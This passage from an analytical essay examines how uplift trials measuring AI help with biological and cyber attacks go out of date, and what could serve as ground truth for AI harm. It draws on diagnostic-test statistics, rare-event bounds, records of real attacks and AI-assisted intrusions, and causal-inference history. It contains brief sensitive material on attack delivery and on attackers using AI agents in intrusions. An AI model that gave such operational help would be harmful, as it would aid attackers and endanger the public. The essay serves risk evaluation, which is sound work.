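Delays may also matter more than they used to. Using Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, a six-month delay now spans about as much progress as an eleven-month delay used to. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also suggests rapid progress. The company estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October.

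None of this shows how much a novice's chances in a laboratory have improved. Time horizons and benchmark indexes use well-defined tasks that are easy to check, and nobody has shown that laboratory uplift grows at the same rate, or even steadily. Anyone who infers laboratory uplift from these measures is assuming, as the heart-drug researchers did, that an early outcome predicts a late one. The figures are a reason to doubt that a result from mid-2025 still holds, but they can't provide an updated result.

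### Four kinds of ageing

A result can go out of date because a new model is released or because people get better at using the models they already have. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. However, Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement over developers' first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor.

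Meanwhile, the control group's ordinary tools increasingly include AI. Active Site had to block the AI summaries that search engines now show above their results, and METR let developers in the no-AI condition use search engines even though some rely on AI behind the scenes. A team that blocks these features compares AI with a version of the internet that is disappearing, but a team that leaves them in gives its control group some AI too.

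Suppose 10 percent of people complete a dangerous task with the ordinary internet and 30 percent with a chatbot. Two years later, search engines answer questions as well as the old chatbot did, and the rates have risen to 30 and 40 percent. Uplift has fallen from 20 points to 10, although more people in both groups can now complete the task. Another interviewee compared this to the frog that doesn't notice the water getting hotter. Teams can avoid mistaking lower uplift for lower risk by always reporting the success rates along with the gap. They can also compare new results with a current control group, to measure what one more model would add to the risk, and with an old, fixed baseline, to measure how far the risk has already grown.

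The last kind of ageing happens during the study. Companies can alter a model on their own servers without changing its name, which is what happened to the interviewee whose cybersecurity model began refusing requests. According to Paskov and colleagues, the damage depends on who is affected. If everyone in the AI group gets the update at the same time, the comparison with the control group can still be fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. If some people finish before the update and others start after it, they have received different treatments under the same label. Active Site's participants all started together and got the new models together, so its comparison remained fair, but the result describes a mixture of models, most of them from before August.

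### Why reassurance expires first

Better models are more likely to overturn a trial's finding of no uplift than a finding of uplift. If a model helps people do something dangerous, a better one will usually help at least as much, so the warning still applies. But a better model might provide uplift even if the tested one didn't.

The same reasoning applies to each end of a confidence interval. The lower end is the least a model helps, which usually holds for better models too, while the upper end is the most it could help, which holds only for the models in the trial and weaker ones. For finishing the core laboratory tasks, Active Site's interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62 times the internet group's success rate. The upper end was the reassuring part, but it does not cover the models of 2026. The lower end was so low that we can infer almost nothing from it about better models. The trial's most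 durable number may be the 6.6 percent success rate with the internet alone, which will stay useful until ordinary search tools change too much.

METR's trial is a good example of how a reassuring result can go out of date. In mid-2025, someone worried about AI speeding up AI research could have taken comfort from the trial's finding that AI slowed developers down by 19 percent. By early 2026, METR believed this effect had probably changed, though it couldn't say by how much.

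The rule has exceptions because developers can add safeguards, as Anthropic did when it released Fable 5 with filters on frontier biological research. A trial that found uplift from an unprotected model would then overstate the help available to the public, unless people found a way around the filters. But the filters don't make the model less capable, and someone has to test whether they work. A safeguard on one company's model also doesn't protect a rival's model or one that people have already downloaded. It seems fair to let a finding of uplift stand until a developer has evidence that its safeguards remove the uplift.

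Newer models are also not always more helpful for a particular task. In Anthropic's virus protocol trial, biologists scored lower with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5, though possibly by chance. A large uplift in a very small trial may be luck, so researchers should run another trial before anyone treats it as permanent.

Some null results could stay valid for years, and Active Site's might if hand skills were the main obstacle. But a developer would have to show that they were, and in the recount of the DNA assembly task, faulty plans also stopped many people. Without such evidence, a null result should come with an expiry date, perhaps the release of the next clearly stronger model.

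### Faster trials, rolling trials and frozen models

Righetti accepts that companies can't run a long trial for every release, because they typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its launch. He proposes running in-depth trials separately, about every six months, and using them to check the benchmarks that companies can run on each new model in between. A trial would then be useful even if the models it tested were out of date, because it would show how far to trust the benchmarks.

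Checking how well test scores predict laboratory success is the best use of a slow trial, but at two trials a year, ten would take five years. Even ten would leave wide uncertainty about how well the scores predict success, as with surrogate endpoints in medicine. The benchmarks would also keep changing, because models beat most of them within months, as Righetti notes. Early trials could still reveal a gross mismatch between scores and laboratory results, as Active Site's did.

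He says the plan works only if a company can reverse its decision, for example by tightening the safeguards on a model that runs on its own servers. If a company publishes the model for anyone to download, a trial that finds uplift three months later comes too late. The plan also fails if even a few months at higher risk would be intolerable. In both cases, the company would need to run a trial before release or have some other strong reason to think the model safe.

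Publication would have to get faster as well. Active Site has advertised a study for September to November 2026. If publishing it took as long as publishing the first trial did, the results would appear around May 2027. A team could shorten the delay by giving governments and developers the main result as soon as it has unblinded the data, then publishing the full paper later.

Righetti also suggests a continuous trial for periods when decision-makers need constant evidence. New participants would keep joining, and the team would observe their performance as new models came out. This would avoid starting from nothing each time, but each model would get few participants. If 20 people started each month and each model stayed current for three months, each model would have 30 people in the AI group and 30 controls. At Active Site's success rate, about two of those controls would finish the core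 tasks. The team would need to measure an easier outcome, such as progress through the steps, or recruit many more people. It would also need to compare each month's AI users with controls who joined in the same month, because the internet and the recruits would be changing too.

Paskov and colleagues' interviewees wanted developers to guarantee a fixed version of a model for the length of a study, and to let researchers use saved versions in a secure setting. That would stop models from changing midway and let other teams repeat a trial, but it wouldn't make the result apply to newer models.

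Saving the tested model might be most useful for later trials. Suppose 20 percent of participants using AI succeeded at a task in 2025. In 2027, a team gives one group the saved 2025 model and another group a new one, and 26 and 40 percent succeed. If the recruits, the task and the rest of the internet were otherwise similar, about 6 points of the increase would come from people's greater skill with AI and 14 from the better model. Without the saved model, the team would see only the rise from 20 to 40 percent and couldn't tell how much of it to expect again from the next release. The developer would have to keep an old model running without its safety filters, which costs money and needs tight security, but a few saved versions would be enough.

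Under all of these proposals, some results would still arrive after the models they concern had been released. Righetti therefore argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial finds that they need them, since the filters that block dangerous biology questions probably took teams of engineers months to develop. Waiting for a positive trial would add those months to the time the trial took. He also recommends deciding in advance which results would trigger the use of the safeguards.

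## What could serve as ground truth for AI harm

Righetti would use slow laboratory trials to check quick benchmarks, but the trials also need to be checked. The obvious thing to check them against is ground truth, the fact that researchers want to measure. For AI harm, at least four different things could count as ground truth.

| Possible ground truth | What it would tell us | What a human study can reveal |
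|---|---|---|
| Harm that has happened | Whether anyone used a model in an attack, and what damage followed | Nothing |
| The change in the probability of harm | How much likelier an attack is than it would be without the model | How often volunteers succeed if they try |
| The model's best performance | How much help the most skilled user could get | A minimum |
| Expert agreement | What specialists conclude about a plan or an answer | Most of it, if enough specialists score the work |

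A safety team deciding whether to release a model mostly needs to know the change in probability. In a simple version, that is

change in expected attacks per year = (N₁ × p₁) − (N₀ × p₀)

where N is the number of people who try in a year, p is the average chance that one of them succeeds, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for the world with the model and the world without it. A human study can estimate p for its volunteers, but not N. Suppose ten people a year try, and the model raises each one's chance from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. Expected attacks rise from one a century to one every 50 years. If the model also makes the project seem feasible to 20 more people with the same chance of success, the figure rises to one every 17 years, although a trial would find the same doubling in both cases.

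Measuring harm also requires defining what the world would be like without the model. If rival companies already offer something equally good, one more release changes little, and a trial that compares the model with the ordinary internet overstates what the release adds. Waiting to see whether attacks occur would not settle the matter quickly either. If attacks happen once a century on average, there is an 82 percent chance of seeing none in 20 years. Even at an average of one every 50 years, the chance is 67 percent.

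A human study gives only a lower bound on the model's best performance, because participants may ask poor questions or ignore good answers. Expert agreement is the easiest of the four to measure, but experts can all make the same mistake. Before Active Site's trial, the typical forecaster expected AI users to succeed about five times as often as they did.

### When the reference makes mistakes

*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere et al., 2019) defines a gold standard as a test with perfect sensitivity (it finds everyone who has the condition) and perfect specificity (it clears everyone who doesn't). Many tests that doctors call gold standards don't meet this definition. For example, researchers evaluate new malaria tests against an expert microscopist's readings, although *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* notes that an individual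 microscopist's accuracy is usually unknown.

Mistakes in the reference count against the test under evaluation. Suppose specialists label attack plans as workable or unworkable, and are right 80 percent of the time. A perfect test would agree with them only 80 percent of the time. An independent test that is right 90 percent of the time would agree with them when both are right and when both are wrong:

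0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

If specialists' labels serve as ground truth and 80 percent of them are correct, an automated grader that copied every label, mistakes included, would score 100 percent while being right only 80 percent of the time. A grader that was always right would score 80 percent, lower than a rough imitation that matched 85 percent of the specialists' labels.

The distortion is worse when real danger is rare. Suppose 20 plans out of 1,000 would work, and specialists correctly classify 90 percent of the workable plans and 90 percent of the others. They will flag 18 workable plans and 98 unworkable ones as dangerous. A perfect test flags only the 20 that would work, so when scored against the specialists' judgments, it appears to miss 98 of the 116 dangerous plans.

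Medical statisticians have several ways of estimating accuracy without a perfect reference, and each depends on an assumption.

| Method | What researchers do | What they must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Adjust the result for the reference's known error rates | The error rates are right, and the two tests' errors are related in a known way |
| Composite reference | Combine several imperfect tests by a rule fixed in advance, leaving out the one under evaluation | The combination is accurate enough to act as the reference |
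| Panel diagnosis | Ask a group of experts to decide each case | The panel's decision is close to the truth |
| Latent class analysis | Estimate every test's accuracy from the pattern of agreement among them | All the tests track the same hidden condition, and the model describes their shared errors correctly |

In the example, a team that knew the specialists were right 80 percent of the time could calculate the independent test's true accuracy as (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.9. But to learn the specialists' accuracy, the team would have to carry out plans the specialists had scored, which is possible only for harmless projects.

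Latent class analysis estimates the accuracy of several tests without an answer key, but its estimates can be wrong when the tests share errors. Three yes-or-no tests can produce eight patterns of results, whose frequencies give seven independent proportions. There are also seven unknowns: the share of plans that would work, and the sensitivity and specificity of each test. If the tests' errors are independent, researchers can usually solve for all seven. Suppose three graders are each right 80 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, any two would agree on 68 percent of plans. But if they learned the same mistaken ideas in training and make identical errors, they agree on every plan, and researchers who assume independence would estimate that all three are perfect. Researchers can model shared errors, but Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that different models can fit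 the same data well and still give different estimates of accuracy.

The other assumption is also a problem for AI. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* stresses that all the tests must correspond to the same underlying disease, but a biology quiz, a score for a written plan and a laboratory result probably reflect different abilities. A latent class analysis of the three would estimate whatever they have in common, which might be general scientific competence.

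### Rare successes and exceptional users

Some of the most reassuring results in this field are zeros. Suppose none of the 77 people in Active Site's AI group had completed the core tasks, instead of the four who did. The true success rate could still be almost 4 percent. To find the highest rate that reasonably fits such a result, statisticians look for the rate p that would produce no successes among n people only 5 percent of the time:

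(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

If an event has not occurred in a group, the "rule of three" sets the upper 95 percent confidence limit on its true rate at three divided by the group's size, which is 3.9 percent for 77 people. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. It works for groups of more than 30, and smaller groups need the exact formula. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, all ten participants' plans had at least one critical failure, but by the exact formula the true share of plans without one could have been as high as 26 percent.

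To show that the rate was below 1 in 10,000, a team would need to test about 30,000 people and see no successes. At Active Site's roughly $12,400 per participant, that would cost about $370 million.

Treating the upper limit as a best estimate can backfire, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns against doing so in further calculations. For example, if nobody succeeded in the internet group either, a cautious team might assign both groups a rate of 4 percent and then calculate that AI adds nothing. The paper recommends a Bayesian analysis that uses what is already known about the event, because supposedly neutral starting points can disagree. With no successes among 77 people, two common neutral starting points give average estimates of 1.3 and 0.6 percent.

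A trial's main result is also an average, but one exceptional person might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose AI would make the difference between failure and success for one person in 1,000, someone with unusual patience and some relevant skill. A random sample of 77 people would have a 93 percent chance of including no one like that, but a group of 5,000 people who wanted to cause mass harm would include about five.

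Nobody knows whether there are 5,000 such people. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Dario Amodei's fear that there may be many malicious but otherwise average people, one of whom would eventually kill millions if there were an easy way to do it. It also notes that US universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. This suggests that few people are both able and willing to attack, but AI could enable people who already want to.

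A team interested in exceptional users should not rely on random recruits. It could look for the most capable people it can find, give them more time, and report the best result as well as the average. This can prove that success is possible, but it can't show how common it would be.

### The record of attacks

Terrorism databases contain too few biological attacks to show whether AI has changed the risk. Mouton and colleagues counted only 36 in fifty years, and Amazon had to base its thresholds on plots that mostly failed. According to Transformer, the deadliest biological attack in modern US history is still the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people.

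Failures are hard to learn from because they can have several causes. In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult made sarin, a chemical weapon, and released it on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people. The cult had planned to spread the liquid as an aerosol, which could have killed hundreds, but its members instead punctured bags of it with umbrella tips. An AI model that helped only with chemistry might have changed little, while one that helped with logistics might have made the attack far worse. In other plots, the attackers may have lacked money, lost interest or been caught, and investigators may keep the reasons secret. The record also leaves out plots that nobody discovered.

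Transformer reports that no AI-enabled biological attack has taken place, and Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself. This is weak evidence that the risk is low. ChatGPT has been available for about four years, and by the rule of three, four years without an attack are compatible with an average of up to 3 / 4 = 0.75 attacks a year.

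AI companies can see attempts that never reach a database. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. The company does not claim that any of them intended harm, and the same work could have led to vaccines or medicines. In one case, it judged that Claude had mainly given clerical help. In another, a user drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. These cases can't serve as ground truth for harm, but they are relevant to trial design because the users were working scientists, some with access to specialised laboratories, while most uplift trials have tested novices.

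Companies also lose evidence when they intervene. Mediafax's *WSJ*, a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, says that OpenAI banned users who asked ChatGPT about making biological weapons but did not alert the authorities. People familiar with similar requests to other chatbots couldn't tell whether the users were serious or testing the system. A ban may well be the right decision, but nobody then learns what the user would have done, just as a doctor who treats every patient with a suspicious scan never learns which of them would have become ill.

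Even when an attack is well documented, we may not be able to tell what the model contributed. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a user who had described gun violence to ChatGPT, but decided the case did not meet its threshold for telling the police. Eight months later, according to Mother Jones' *The chilling role of ChatGPT in mass shootings and other violence* (2026), that user killed eight people in British Columbia. Local police already knew of other worrying behaviour by the user. The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization* mentions at least five other cases worldwide in which lone extremists consulted chatbots before attacks. The harm in such cases is certain, but we don't know whether the attackers would have done the same without a chatbot.

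### Cybercrime and its victims

Cybercrime provides many more outcomes. Anthropic describes real operations between December 2025 and August 2026 in which attackers used Claude. In one, criminals broke into a software company and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another, an attacker used a single stolen access token to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

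Anthropic defines uplift in these cases as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it, and judges it by speed, scale and depth. But it can observe only what happened with AI. Its investigators believe that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier, which is plausible, but the criminal group behind several cases was already known for large data thefts. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes an attacker with a zero-day exploit (an attack on a software flaw unknown to its maker) that Google thinks AI helped develop. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google may have prevented this by finding it first, so there is no damage to measure.

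The largest of these datasets has similar limits. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They also chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, and Claude itself graded the attackers' technical sophistication.

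Undetected attackers may differ from those who get caught. If 100 clumsy and 100 skilled groups used a model, and the company caught 80 of the clumsy ones and 20 of the skilled ones, four in five of the attackers in its records would be clumsy, even though only half of all the groups were. People who run a model on their own computers would not appear in those records.

Victims' records could fill some of these gaps, because a company's logs may record when an intruder entered and when data left, even if no AI developer noticed. Researchers could measure uplift on several kinds of hacking task, then check whether real attackers sped up most on the tasks where volunteers had gained most. Guru and colleagues' data could help them choose realistic tasks. For example, 69 percent of the accounts used AI to develop attack tools, but only 6.5 percent used it to move from one machine to another inside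 a victim's network. Trials that predicted real incidents well would be the best evidence yet for the method, but they would not validate trials in biology, where an attacker also needs materials and bench skills.

### How researchers established that smoking causes cancer

Researchers can sometimes show that something is deadly without a randomized trial. By 1959 there was strong evidence that cigarettes cause lung cancer, although nobody had been assigned to smoke. Burney (1959), then the US surgeon general, reported annual lung cancer deaths of 7 per 100,000 for non-smokers, 47 for light smokers, 86 for moderate smokers and 166 for heavy smokers. The risk also fell after people quit, most for those who had quit at least ten years earlier.

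Sceptics argued that some hidden trait might make people both smoke and develop cancer. Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues replied in *Smoking and lung cancer* that the difference in risk was too large for this to be believable. Smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers. If smoking had no effect, the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, because even if only people with the trait got lung cancer, the groups' cancer rates could not differ by a larger factor than their rates of the trait. Heavy smokers had about 60 times the risk of non-smokers, so the trait would have to be at least 60 times as common among them. If 60 percent of heavy smokers had it, no more than 1 percent of non-smokers could, and nobody could suggest a plausible trait that fit.

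Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, notes that Cornfield and colleagues could not refute every objection. They made their case by comparing how well each explanation fitted several kinds of evidence. For example, some critics said that the non-smokers in long-term studies might have been unusually healthy at the start. If so, the gap in deaths between smokers and non-smokers should have narrowed with time, but it grew. The strengths of independent evidence multiply, so three independent findings that are each five times as likely if smoking causes cancer as if it doesn't would together favour that explanation by 125 to 1.

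Smoking researchers had many deaths to study and could compare people who smoked different amounts, had quit or had never smoked. Research on catastrophic AI misuse lacks such evidence because there are no catastrophes to count, and a new model reaches millions of people at once, which makes it hard to find a comparable group without access. Cybercrime is closer to the smoking case, since researchers could compare attackers who use AI heavily with those who use it little. But the size of the effect matters there too. Better detection could explain much of the 1.7-fold rise in risky accounts, but it would be much less likely to explain a ninefold rise.

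Anyone who waited for comparable evidence about catastrophic misuse would be waiting for the deaths that safety work is supposed to prevent.

### Earning trust without an outcome to check

Psychologists have long had to measure things without an adequate criterion, meaning an outcome to check a test against. Nobody can observe anxiety directly, for example, and a psychiatrist's opinion may be no more accurate than the test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) proposed judging such a test by whether its scores fit a web of predictions, called a nomological network. If a test measures anxiety, people with anxiety disorders should score higher than others, scores should rise and fall with physical signs such as sweaty palms after bad news, and scores should be unrelated to things that anxiety does not affect. Each successful prediction makes it more credible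 that the test measures anxiety, although no single prediction serves as the criterion.

The example of the thermometer suggests how researchers might improve on an imperfect reference. People first judged heat by touch, and they believed the mercury column because it roughly agreed with what they felt. They came to trust it more than touch because it also gave consistent melting points and fitted what scientists knew about gases. Expert graders could serve as the same kind of starting reference for AI risk. A new measure might at first need to agree roughly with their judgments, and later become reliable enough to correct them.

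A measure of dangerous help from AI should also satisfy several predictions.

| Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Trained virologists do better than novices when neither has AI | Supported on the Virology Capabilities Test, 22 percent to 5, though with different time limits |
| A gain on test questions goes with a gain in the laboratory | Not supported so far, since AI users gained a lot on questions but not clearly in Active Site's trial |
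| A stronger model gives more help on the same task | Unclear, since biologists scored lower with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5, possibly by chance |
| Writing a longer answer does not by itself raise the score | Doubtful for completeness in OpenAI's GPT-4 study |

Cronbach and Meehl warn that when two measures of the same thing disagree, researchers can't tell whether one of the measures or the idea behind both is wrong. Researchers could respond to the laboratory result by dividing "dangerous help" into help with planning and help with laboratory work. That is reasonable if the division leads to new predictions that could fail. One such prediction is that AI will help most with tasks people can finish at a computer, though the DNA assembly results already cast doubt on it. Cronbach and Meehl would call it rationalization if researchers explained away each failure without making a new prediction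 that could fail.

Their discussion of coaching applies almost directly to AI. A test measures something useful if coaching that raises pupils' scores also improves their schoolwork, and it is a poor measure if only the scores rise. AI is a kind of coach, which is another reason to give a short biology test to everyone in a laboratory trial.

This approach needs a good theory to reach beyond what anyone can observe. Physicists can infer the sun's temperature without putting a thermometer there because well-tested laws connect that temperature to things they can measure. No comparable theory connects a volunteer's success with a harmless virus to an attacker's success with a dangerous one. Even within psychology, Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice on validating measures, so nobody knows how valid many popular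 measures are.

### Whether to drop the phrase

For catastrophic misuse, there is a good case for dropping the term "gold standard". Nobody can check a human study against catastrophes that have not happened, and ethical limits rule out a realistic test. The term also encourages people to assume that a benchmark is wrong whenever it disagrees with a human study, when the two may be measuring different parts of the risk. Doctors call microscopy a gold standard even though microscopists make mistakes, but doctors can often discover those mistakes later, from another test or from what happens to the patient, while a safety team has no such follow-up.

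Some measures would still be better than others if researchers stopped using the term "gold standard." Researchers can partly check a measure by using a second panel of graders, testing a harmless version of a plan, or trying a different task. A measure that passes these checks deserves more trust than one that fails them or hasn't been checked. For a narrow question, such as whether a novice has kept cells alive, researchers can reasonably check both test questions and graders against an instrument reading. Surrogate validation in medicine similarly checks an early measure against a later one.

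Such checks rank measures by quality but don't show how far the best one is from the truth. A team could have good reason to trust a laboratory trial more than a set of graded plans and still not know whether the trial's estimate of the real risk is off by a factor of two or a hundred. The ranking might also differ between harmless and dangerous tasks, particularly if graders know more about the dangerous organism than experiments on a laboratory stand-in can reveal.
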